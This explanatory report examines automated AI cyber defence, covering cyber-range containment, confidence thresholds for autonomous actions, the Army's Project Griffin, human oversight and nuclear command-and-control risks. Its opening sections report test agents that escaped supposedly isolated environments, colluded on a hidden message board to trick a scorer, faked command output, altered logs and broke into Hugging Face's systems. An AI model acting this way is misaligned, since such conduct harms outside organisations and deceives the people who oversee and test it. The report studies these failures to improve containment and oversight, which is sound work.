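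METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

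Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents copied a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords and keys to Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion and then disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the attack until 19 July. The company traced it to its agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. It then locked away the model mainly responsible and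 delayed the training of its most advanced models.

A team at OpenAI had already noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was, and testing resumed after repairs. In hindsight, OpenAI believes that its programs for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on this test. Greenblatt notes that the outside investigation did not examine how well the safeguards worked.

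Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

### Keeping the attack inside the range

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's products for defensive cyber warfare, called the Hugging Face case a "reality check". He was talking about agents that defend networks, but the case applies even more directly to agents trained to attack them.

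A realistic military cyber range needs software updates, user accounts and log storage. If it shares any of these services with a working network, that service connects the two, however well the owner has isolated the individual machines. OpenAI is redesigning its test environments so that breaking into one part does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also plans continuous automated attacks on the barriers. A range's owner could test its barriers the same way before each exercise, using a program that tries to escape but carries no harmful payload.

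The range also has to keep its record of events where the attacker cannot change it. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately faked command output in more than 7% of the transcripts, mostly in simple trials of the method. They also altered some logs, though not the ones from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. If the attacking agent keeps the only record, a purple team could calculate its time to detect from invented data. On the Swedish range, Lore's log sits in a separate administrative layer, and neither attacker nor defender can enter the monitoring part of the network.

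Someone must be able to stop the test quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it intends to move towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Thirty minutes is too long for a range next to a military network, since the average criminal in CrowdStrike's figures needs only 29 minutes to reach another machine. A range can instead shut down automatically at the first sign that an agent has left it, and people can investigate afterwards. Stopping an exercise by mistake loses only a few hours of practice, whereas mistakenly isolating a fuel database can ground aircraft.

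Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, or for stopping safely. Exercise planners can help by checking that each task has a solution and by setting a limit on time and computing power.

These measures only partly help with the Army's red team agents, because testing a working network means letting the attacker in. Equipment the agent does not control then has to enforce the limits, for example through a firewall that lets it reach only approved addresses and through passwords that expire when the mission ends. The owner should also try the agent on a copy of the network first, and have someone on watch who can cut its connection.

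When a test goes wrong, METR wants independent investigators to establish the cause, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to provide the basic facts sooner. A military investigation would need people with security clearances who do not report to the commander of the range.

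If an automated attacker escaped from a military range, it could also cause diplomatic problems. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and the public explanation that it had come from a company's test. A foreign ministry or power company that traced an intrusion to an American military range would have good reason to think it deliberate. The range's owner therefore needs to decide before the exercise who will warn the victim and how to prove that the intrusion was an accident.

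## Which defensive actions should a machine take without waiting for a person?

A mistaken shutdown does far more harm on a working network than on a cyber range, so how freely software should act depends on how much harm each action would do if the alarm were false. Software can reasonably block a single outside address on slight suspicion. It should isolate a command server only when it estimates that an attack is almost certain and there is good reason to trust that estimate.

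### The confidence threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack. If the attack is real, acting avoids a loss *L*. If the activity was harmless, acting costs *C* in lost service. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose that wrongly blocking an outside address does 1 unit of harm, and that blocking a real attacker prevents 50. Blocking then does more good than harm on average if the probability that the address belongs to an attacker is above 1/51, or about 2%. If wrongly isolating a command server does 500 units of harm, and isolating a compromised one prevents 50, the threshold is 500/550, or about 91%.

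The loss avoided must be net of the damage done by isolation, which takes the server out of service whether or not the attack is real. If isolation does 500 of damage, the attack must threaten 550 to leave a net gain of 50. If the attack threatens only 50, isolating the server does more harm than the attack would, however certain the alarm. An owner who enters the damage from the attack without subtracting the damage done by the response will set the threshold far too low.

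The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the software can also ask a person. Let *d* be the share of the loss that occurs while the software waits for an answer, and assume for now that the person always judges correctly. Acting alone is then better than asking only when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *d* × *L*). If the attacker is so slow that waiting does no harm, *d* is 0 and the software should always ask. If half the loss occurs during the wait, the threshold for acting alone is about 95% for the command server and 4% for the outside address.

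### How time, mission and bad estimates change the answer

The cost of a reversible action depends on how long it lasts. At the air base, say that isolating the fuel database costs 0.5 a minute when no flights are due and 5 a minute when aircraft are waiting for fuel. If isolation avoids a loss of 50, the software needs these probabilities before it acts:

| Time until somebody can reverse a mistake | No flights due | Aircraft waiting |
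|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5% | 33% |
| 40 minutes | 29% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 96% |

Temporary isolation can therefore be sensible where permanent isolation would not be. The software could cut off the database 6 minutes after the intruder enters, well before the average criminal moves on, and the two officers could have their forty-minute discussion while it is cut off. Ending the isolation automatically unless an officer extends it limits the harm from a mistake even when nobody answers the telephone, but a patient attacker may wait for the timer to run out.

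Somebody also has to change the thresholds when the mission changes. US Cyber Command already orders military networks into graduated readiness levels called Cyber Protection Conditions, which could serve this purpose. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) describes how units carry out these orders as largely manual, inconsistent and error-prone, and presents a prototype that enforces them centrally. Central control would prevent a base from being left on outdated settings, but it would also spread a mistaken setting to every base at once.

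All these calculations assume that the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the events it scores at 90% turn out to be attacks. Because attacks are rare, developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless events, which can easily spoil its calibration. A score of 0.93 from such a classifier means a 93% chance that the event is hostile if half of all events are hostile. On a network where only 100 events in 10 million are hostile, the same evidence implies a probability of about 1 in 7,500, too low to justify even blocking an address. Developers can correct for this if they know the true share of hostile events, but that share changes in war.

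Bad calibration does most harm with disruptive actions. If the software reports a probability of 95% when the true figure is 60%, blocking an address still gains 29.6 on average. Isolating the command server would appear to gain 22.5 but would actually lose 170. Disruptive actions are also rare, so there are few past cases to check. If the software was right in 19 of 20 cases that it scored at 95%, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 75% to nearly 100%. The owner therefore cannot tell whether it exceeds the 91% at which isolating the server breaks even.

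An enemy can exploit a low threshold for blocking addresses. If the base blocks any address with a 2% chance of being hostile, an attacker can send suspicious messages under an ally's forged address and make the base cut off the ally. The owner should therefore list the addresses the mission depends on and require a person's approval before the software blocks them.

### When sound decisions add up to an outage

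Several actions can each pass their threshold and together cause a disaster. Suppose the air base has ten servers sharing its message traffic, and any six can carry the load. Isolating one does only 5 units of harm, so the threshold is 9%. A faulty update then makes all ten behave oddly, and the detector gives each a 20% chance of being compromised. Isolating any one appears to have an average net benefit of 6, so the software isolates all ten and the base loses its message traffic.

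It is a mistake to treat ten alarms with one cause as ten separate problems. If losing the whole service does 500 units of harm, and there is an 80% chance that the alarms are false, then taking all ten servers offline does an average of 400 units of needless harm. Even if stopping a real attack on all ten servers prevented 500 units of harm, the 20% chance that the attack is real would make that benefit only 100 units on average.

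Several agents can cause the same problem without any detector being wrong. Two agents might each cut a different link, one the main and one the backup, because each assumes the other link will stay up. A shared record of current and pending actions helps, provided the software recalculates after each action how much disruption the next would cause. The owner can also set a cap, such as four of ten servers isolated without approval. But an attacker who knows the cap could use decoys to trigger four isolations, then attack the other six servers while the software waits for approval.

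### Project Griffin's design

The US Army's Project Griffin is the most detailed public plan for software that makes these choices. Its central component is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to the request to industry that Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces, IRON would automate "Take Action" defence on the Army's part of the US military information network. At the air base, a case might run like this:

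1. IRON receives alerts about the supply clerk's log-ins from several sensors in near real time.
2. It examines the context to decide whether they are a genuine threat.
3. It compares its confidence with the threshold for each possible response.
4. It sends a command, such as isolating a machine or blocking traffic, to a security tool the Army already runs.
5. It opens or updates a service ticket, so that a record exists of every action.

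Security engineers call the tool in the fourth step a policy enforcement point. In an example from NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, one component detects an odd pattern in a user's access and instructs an enforcement point to end the connection. DefenseScoop reports that IRON's enforcement points would include Tychon, which manages individual computers, and Microsoft's Defender antivirus tool. IRON could do only what its enforcement points can do, but they reach a great many machines, and an intruder who took control of IRON could use all of those tools. Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, warned that if adversaries attack vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed."

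IRON's commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. No single threshold would suit all of them, and the Army asks for several, which Pentagon and Army administrators can set, adjust and audit by hand. A Pentagon rule from September requires a person to approve AI-written changes to critical functions. The rule covers scripts as well as programs, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It would probably not apply to installing a supplier's patch, but it might well apply if an agent wrote its own patch, or a new script during an attack. That is a good argument for giving IRON a fixed set of commands.

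The request also includes a "master kill switch" that would stop pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds. But a firewall command may take effect in less than a second, before the switch could stop it. The most disruptive actions therefore need a built-in delay of, say, thirty seconds for the switch to be useful. The base can accept that delay against an attacker who needs 29 minutes.

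*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported on 28 October that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 applicants for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million. An executive at World Wide Technology called its part a prototype and said that a partner, Crogl, would help connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said that the first award would cover responses within limits that people set (MeriTalk, 2026). The pilot is too new to have produced results, and public summaries of the request don't give a maximum rate of wrong actions, which would be the most important number for judging the pilot.

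### What undo cannot restore

IRON must also have an "undo" function that reverses the commands it has sent to the enforcement points. This reduces the harm from many mistakes, but reversing a command does not always reverse its effects.

| Action | What undo restores | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | The connection | Messages that arrived during the block and that nobody sends again |
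| Disable the clerk's account | Access to the account | A delivery that the clerk should have booked before take-off |
| Isolate the fuel database | The connection | The take-off time, and agreement between the database and the fuel the base issued on paper |
| Wipe a machine | Nothing, unless a clean copy exists | Traces of the intruder that investigators need |
| Patch a program | The old version, with its vulnerability | Data that the new version has already converted to another format |

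An action can also be undone remotely only if the command reaches the machine. Tools that isolate a computer usually leave a channel open for their own instructions, but a block at a firewall may close it, and a technician then has to go to the machine. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed in 2024 needed manual repair for a similar reason. A successful test on one machine is weak evidence that a large mistake can be fully undone. If undo works 99% of the time and IRON wrongly isolates 100 machines, there is only a 37% chance that all of them come back.

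Even a correct action can have an effect that nobody can undo. A blocked spy learns that the defenders have noticed him, and he may switch to a second way in that they have not found. Once the software blocks him, the defenders can no longer choose to watch him for a week instead. The undo function also needs protection, because an intruder who can use it can readmit himself.

### Trust by stages

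Army Cyber Command is deciding task by task how much its AI agents may do. Its Task Force Lexington, the small team that built the command's first agents, gives each agent the work role of a human specialist. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", according to *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (AFCEA, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents practise in an isolated test environment before people let them work on the Army's network. A governance board then decides whether an agent may perform a task unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

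In October 2026 Eubank, the head of the command, said that a human in the loop safeguarded all the agents' work. He also said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check alone would not put a human in the loop in the strict sense, because it could not stop a wrong command issued earlier that day. In August he had described people as both "in and on the loop". In these remarks he did not say which commands a person approves beforehand and which a person only reviews afterwards.

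Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point", but did not say how many tasks they had completed. Even after 1,000 tasks without an incident, the true incident rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 30 incidents in the next 10,000 tasks. The command also retrains agents when they make mistakes, which is sensible but changes the agent, so its earlier record becomes weaker evidence of what it will do next.

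He also said that an agent had done in two days what would take an analytics support officer six months. Even if the work was accurate, speed at analysis does not show that an agent can judge when to isolate a server. Treating agents like human trainees also has a limit, because every copy of an agent is likely to make the same mistake, while officers with the same training will often make different ones.

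The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, also expects to move in stages. Brian Hermann, its acquisition chief for cyber, wants to automate 75 to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work, MeriTalk reports. At first, AI would write response rules and people would approve each one before it took effect. Once operators were comfortable with the results, some rules would take effect immediately, though Hermann said the automation probably wouldn't be perfect.

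The second stage is a big step because a rule applies repeatedly. If an agent wrongly isolates one machine, a person can reconnect it, but if it writes a rule that wrongly isolates every machine showing a certain pattern, the mistake spreads wherever that pattern occurs. New rules could run for a few days, only recording what they would have done, before they are allowed to act.

Hermann doesn't think the Pentagon is ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale. He asks how officials could accredit such decisions, since accreditation normally approves a known system, and a program that writes its own rules keeps changing. Officials could accredit the program's limits, such as which commands it may issue and on which machines, and require new approval only when those limits change. Hermann also worries that adversaries could hijack the AI or poison the data it learns from.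 Poisoned data can make a detection program miss an attack or raise a false alarm. If the program can also act, the data could make it carry out an attack by disconnecting machines the enemy wants offline.

### Wartime freedom, approval or a veto

Army leaders are considering wider autonomy in war. After the Army's April exercise, Pugh suggested that a wave of attacks during a conflict might justify "a different risk appetite" from peacetime, Breaking Defense reports. Eubank told his staff to work out a continuum of acceptable risk. In 2016 Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen too fast for people to react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates weapon systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon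 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The threshold formula only partly supports wider autonomy in wartime. If war raises the loss avoided by isolating a command server from 50 to 500, the threshold falls from 91% to 50%. But commanders also depend on the server more in war, and if the loss from wrongly isolating it rises tenfold too, the threshold returns to 91%. Detectors also tend to make more mistakes in war. The Army therefore needs a separate setting for each system, since war may justify quicker action on office email and slower action on the fuel database. It should also exercise the wartime settings in peacetime so that they are tested before they are needed.

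A stricter policy would require a person to approve every consequential action. People can consider facts that the alerts do not contain, such as the aircraft due to leave at five. Programmers could give the software the flight schedule, but they cannot foresee everything that will matter. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's centre for command and control, Scherrenburg similarly argues that systems that act when every indicator shows green respond quickly and consistently, but become risky when events fall outside the limits their designers set. Waiting for approval causes a delay, which is a serious drawback against a fast attacker but hardly matters against a slow one.

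Under a third policy, the software acts and a supervisor can veto or reverse what it does. The Pentagon already accepts this for some weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, exempts certain supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The comparison with cyber defence is imperfect because an intruder using a clerk's password is much harder to tell apart from the clerk than an incoming missile is from anything the ship needs.

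A veto also requires somebody with time to use it. A supervisor who needs 6 minutes to examine a case can examine 10 an hour. If the software acts 60 times an hour, she never looks at 50 of those actions, and they go ahead because nobody objected.

Whether a mistake can be reversed is a better basis for dividing decisions between software and people than whether the country is at war. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which favours more autonomy, also calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. On that basis, software could block most outside addresses or suspend an ordinary account for a few minutes without approval. It could isolate the fuel database if the isolation expired automatically, an officer received an immediate alert and no aircraft were waiting. A person would approve wiping a machine, isolating a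 command server or sending any command to control equipment. These divisions rest on invented costs, which each network's owner would have to replace with real ones.

### Is approval real oversight?

A person who approves everything a machine proposes adds delay but no protection. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Those with a reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always correct. The volunteers were not security analysts, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the problem would be on a military network.

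Something similar has happened on government networks without any AI. The Cipher Brief recounts a 2025 ProPublica report on Microsoft's "digital escorts". Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and Americans with the required status entered the changes for them to satisfy Pentagon restrictions. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. The Cipher Brief also cites Israeli reporting on a system called Lavender, whose operators were under pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to verify.

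Better evidence for human judgement comes from the Swedish range, where five people outscored trained agents at defending a network. But they chose their own actions, which is a different task from judging an agent's recommendation. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which security analysts approve or reject an agent's containment actions under time pressure.

The threshold formula can show how good a reviewer must be. Let *r* be the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. If she accepts all the correct ones, approval is worth the delay when

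(1 − *p*) × *r* × *C* > *p* × *d* × *L*.

A reviewer who never rejects a wrong proposal only delays the response. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the command server is under attack. Acting when there is no attack would do 500 units of harm, and leaving an attack unanswered would do 50. If 30% of the attack's damage happens while the request waits for approval, the reviewer must reject at least 57% of wrong proposals for the review to be worth the delay. If half the damage happens during the wait, she must reject at least 95% of them.

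An armed force can measure *r*, the share of mistaken proposals that a reviewer rejects, by planting known mistakes among the machine's proposals during an exercise. The exercise should run at the pace expected in war, because a reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten with six minutes per proposal may catch far fewer with thirty seconds. Officials could also use the result to tell when approval is no longer worth the delay, instead of guessing.

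### Which rules apply?

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive's 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it does not govern anything IRON might do.

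That text may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, but no updated version seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the exclusion will survive. Removing it would still not settle how much human judgment is required. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition, and that American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level depends on the circumstances.

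Other rules do apply to cyber agents. The same memorandum orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI is used lawfully. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 reprints, require that people be able to deactivate any deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways.

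The important authorisation for action on the Army's own network may come long before an attack. An administrator who lets IRON isolate command servers at 91% has in effect authorised every isolation above that figure. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore have authority over both the network and the mission that depends on it, as the two officers at the air base do between them. The record should show who set the threshold, when and on what evidence. Otherwise, a watch officer who had seconds to intervene may be blamed for a mistake.

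A response outside the network raises different legal questions. Suppose the intruder at the air base controls his programs from a server in a neutral country. The base can block the server's address at its own firewall without changing anything on the server, but deleting his program from the server means entering a computer in another state, which may violate that state's sovereignty. If the response did damage comparable to a physical attack, it could count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but most intrusions fall well short of one, and any forceful response must be necessary and proportionate. Those judgements depend on the severity of the harm and the political situation, and network alerts contain very little information about either.

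Software that strikes back may also hit the wrong target, because intruders often work through hijacked machines, which could belong to a neutral party such as a hospital. That party's government might take the strike for a deliberate attack. The victim may not even know who the attacker is, as when Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems without knowing that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. In wartime, whoever strikes back must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and weigh the harm to civilians, which is difficult when the same cables and servers carry both kinds of traffic.

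The boundary of a network is not always obvious. The contractors who file delivery notes at the air base own their computers, and the logistics program may run in a commercial cloud. Contracts determine whether IRON may isolate those machines, so somebody has to read them before an attack. The Army's request limits IRON to the Army's own part of the military network. But when Pugh announced the pilot, he spoke of using agents to scale "network defense and disruption" and did not say whose networks the agents would disrupt.

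## What would automated defence change in nuclear command and control?

A mistaken containment action can leave an air base without fuel for an hour, but on a nuclear-command network it could hide a missile launch from a president or stop an order from reaching a submarine. American officers still want more AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and some of the uses they describe come close to automated cyber defence. No public source seems to confirm that software on these networks patches flaws or responds to intruders without human approval, so the debate is mostly about unconfirmed systems.

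### Proposed, funded and deployed

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, set out the official position on 28 October 2024 in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. He said AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). He gave growing cyber security concerns as one reason for wanting AI. He also asked for research into how the effects of AI models might cascade, and into their "indirect integration" into nuclear decisions. "Indirect integration" describes a defender agent well, because the agent could change what a president sees without offering any advice.

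Cotton's command was not ready for much of this. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reports that the command had "a long way to go" in centralising its data, which came in incompatible formats. A detector that learns normal activity needs that data in comparable formats.

At a symposium in 2025, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested that AI could use past data to plan maintenance and upgrades, and that data on cyber security trends could be useful to decision-makers. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) says this suggests AI might help defend NC3, but notes that Rose mentioned it only in passing. Rose described a tool that informs people and did not mention one that acts. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command went further and wanted AI to choose the fastest and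 most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, because some routes might be compromised and a human operator could not tell which. Steering traffic away from a compromised route is very close to a containment action.

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in the think-tank study *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI now in NC3 as narrow programs for jobs such as spotting anomalies and predicting equipment failures. They say expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, strengthen cyber security in nuclear command, but name no such system. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack, reroute messages and recover faster than people could. He adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into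 NC3's critical decision points.

| Use of AI | Public status |
|---|---|
| Combining warning data | In service: Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder, at the US-Canadian command NORAD, merges data from over 300 sensors |
| Predicting equipment failures | In use according to Mishra and Reiner, who give no NC3 example; a possibility according to Rose |
| Studying cyber security trends | Rose's suggestion |
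| Choosing secure routes for messages | Neuman's suggestion |
| Defender agents for military networks in general | DARPA research, according to Hays |
| Automatic patching or response inside NC3 | No public confirmation |

The Pentagon is also paying for new command aircraft, warning satellites and communications satellites, but automated defenders do not appear in the public descriptions of these programmes. Their absence is only weak evidence that none exist, because the government would probably classify them.

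### Why anyone would want it

Modernisation gives attackers more targets. Cortino and Murphy report that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications to internet-like networks and digital services that may not have been proven in all the conditions of a nuclear war. Older equipment was vulnerable too. Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, on a case he heard about from military officials. In the mid-1990s, by his account, the Pentagon found a firewall flaw that might have let outsiders take control of the transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed how crews accept such orders.

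NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) lists attack-detection systems among those vulnerable to hackers. An intruder who reached the program that combines satellite and radar reports could delete the track of a real missile, insert a false one, or shift the recorded times so that two sensors seem to disagree. On a communications network, an intruder could delay an order by a few minutes, which would look like ordinary congestion. Operators might not notice the tampering until they had to rely on the systems, so there is a strong case for software that searches constantly for small inconsistencies.

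Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, says in *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026) that hostile states have already placed disruptive tools deep in "our most sensitive networks and infrastructures", and that AI is magnifying the problem. She was speaking of American networks generally and did not claim that anyone had entered NC3.

Some specialists doubt that a serious attack on NC3 is feasible. The British think tank Chatham House explains that attackers would have to map the system, learn how its parts depend on one another, find a way in, disable the backups, and test their program before planting it. They might have to redo some of that work whenever the owner changed the configuration. Few states could manage it. If an attack takes this much preparation, defenders have months to find the intruder, and waiting a few minutes for human approval matters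 little. Long preparation therefore strengthens the case for automated detection far more than the case for automated response.

War weakens that argument. An intruder already in the network can start deleting files in seconds, and during a nuclear attack the specialists who would approve a response may be dead or out of contact. A command aircraft's crew cannot include an expert on every system aboard. Software that could restore a link when no specialist can be reached would be valuable, but nobody has data from a nuclear war to train or test it on.

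An alternative to better defences is to give up some nuclear capabilities, which *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) warns may be necessary to limit the risk. A communications system that does less needs less software, so it has fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit.

### The morning 50 missiles stopped answering

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. The incident is the best public example of how a small fault can spread through a nuclear-command network, although it involved neither an attacker nor machine learning.

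Five underground launch centres, each normally in charge of ten missiles, took turns checking the missiles' condition over buried cables. One centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews saw "launch facility down" warnings and needed about 45 minutes to isolate the fault. They moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, and most of the other centres soon rejoined the network. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) adds that security forces checked every launch site, which took several hours.

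Burns (2013) reports in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* that investigators found a replacement circuit card an eighth of an inch short of fully seated. Chatham House repeats another explanation, that vibration and heat had dislodged the card, but the investigators' report is the better source. The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the precautions recommended then, such as laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them.

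An aircraft could have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), officials left the backup systems inactive because the country was not on high alert. The incident therefore did not test whether this second launch route would have worked.

The Air Force insisted that nobody could have launched the missiles without authority, but VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* reports that the crews could not have stopped an unauthorised attempt while they were out of contact. Both may be right, since losing one safeguard does not remove the others. Blair's article, reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, adds that officials considered a hack possible until they found the card. President Obama then ordered a wider review, which found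 that hackers might have been able to shut down the missiles' guidance systems through the silos' internet connections.

The incident is evidence both for and against automation. The crews solved the problem by isolating the faulty part, which a machine could have done sooner. Some vehicle and aircraft networks have a bus guardian, a device that cuts off any component that transmits out of turn. It follows a fixed rule that an engineer can test completely. When the 50 missiles stopped communicating, a learned agent might have isolated the right launch centre, or it might have treated the four working centres as part of an attack.

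The 45 minutes also matter because a missile from Russia can reach the United States in less than 30. The crews had time to find the fault on a quiet Saturday, but in a crisis the president might have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether a loose card or an enemy had caused it.

### A false alarm cuts off a radar

A defender agent could cause such an outage while working as designed. Suppose a warning radar in the far north reports to a command post by landline and by satellite, and an agent is allowed to isolate any computer at the site.

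1. During a crisis, the radar's staff work extra shifts and engineers log in from elsewhere to adjust it.
2. The agent learned what is normal from years of peace, so it scores these log-ins as a probable intrusion.
3. It isolates the computer that feeds both links.
4. A satellite then detects heat that could be a missile launch.
5. The command post has no radar track with which to confirm or dismiss the report.

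The United States looks for agreement between independent kinds of sensor, which protects against false warnings as well as missed ones. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American command posts display a Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the warning partly because the radars and satellites themselves showed nothing. If an automated defence had cut off the radars, the officers would have had less reason to doubt it.

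Yearly averages can hide this danger. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the radar twelve times a year, for ten minutes each time. The radar is then available 99.98% of the year. But if six of those isolations fall in a single week of crisis, the radar is unavailable for 0.6% of that week, about 26 times the yearly average.

The confidence threshold used for a fuel database is of little use in setting one for a nuclear warning system. Cutting off a genuine warning and leaving an intruder in the system could both be catastrophic, and nobody can say which would be worse. The software should isolate a suspected intruder at 50% confidence if the two are equally bad, but wait for 99% if cutting off a genuine warning is 100 times worse.

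Hays rates two possible failures of automatic message routing as medium risks. It could accidentally isolate command posts, or it could leave out key decision-makers, so that authority passes in practice to whoever is still connected. He rates a tool that only flags anomalies as low risk. These are one specialist's illustrative ratings, and medium seems too low for a link that carries missile warnings in a crisis. But they do show how much the risk depends on what the software is connected to, since the same anomaly detector becomes far more dangerous once its alarms can operate a switch.

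### One update disables several backups

NC3 relies on having more than one way to do everything. Suppose three separate links can carry an order, and each is out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at once is one in a million. But if all three run the same security software, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that a bad update has disabled them all, the chance of losing every link rises to roughly one in 1,000. Adding a fourth link with the same software would hardly reduce that chance.

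An automatic patching system could cause the land line, the satellite terminal and the radio to fail together. Suppose it finds a flaw in a component that all three use, and writes a patch that passes its tests. It installs the patch on one link, monitors that link for a week, and then updates the other two. The patch contains an error that appears only under very heavy traffic, so all three links stop working when traffic surges on the first day of a war.

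CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed ordinary computers under ordinary conditions, so people noticed it within minutes. Releasing an update in stages works well against faults like that, but it may miss faults that appear only under the conditions NC3 has to survive, which nobody can reproduce in peacetime. American systems differ in age and design, which happens to provide some protection because a fault in one often cannot occur in another. Moving them to common networks and software would make them easier to patch but would remove some of that protection, and an attacker who now has to disable the backups one by one might need only a single flaw to disable them together.

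### Leaders mistake the defence for an attack

An enemy planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to blind the warning system first, so a sudden loss of radar data is a sign of attack. If leaders don't know that their own defence software caused the outage, they may mistake it for one.

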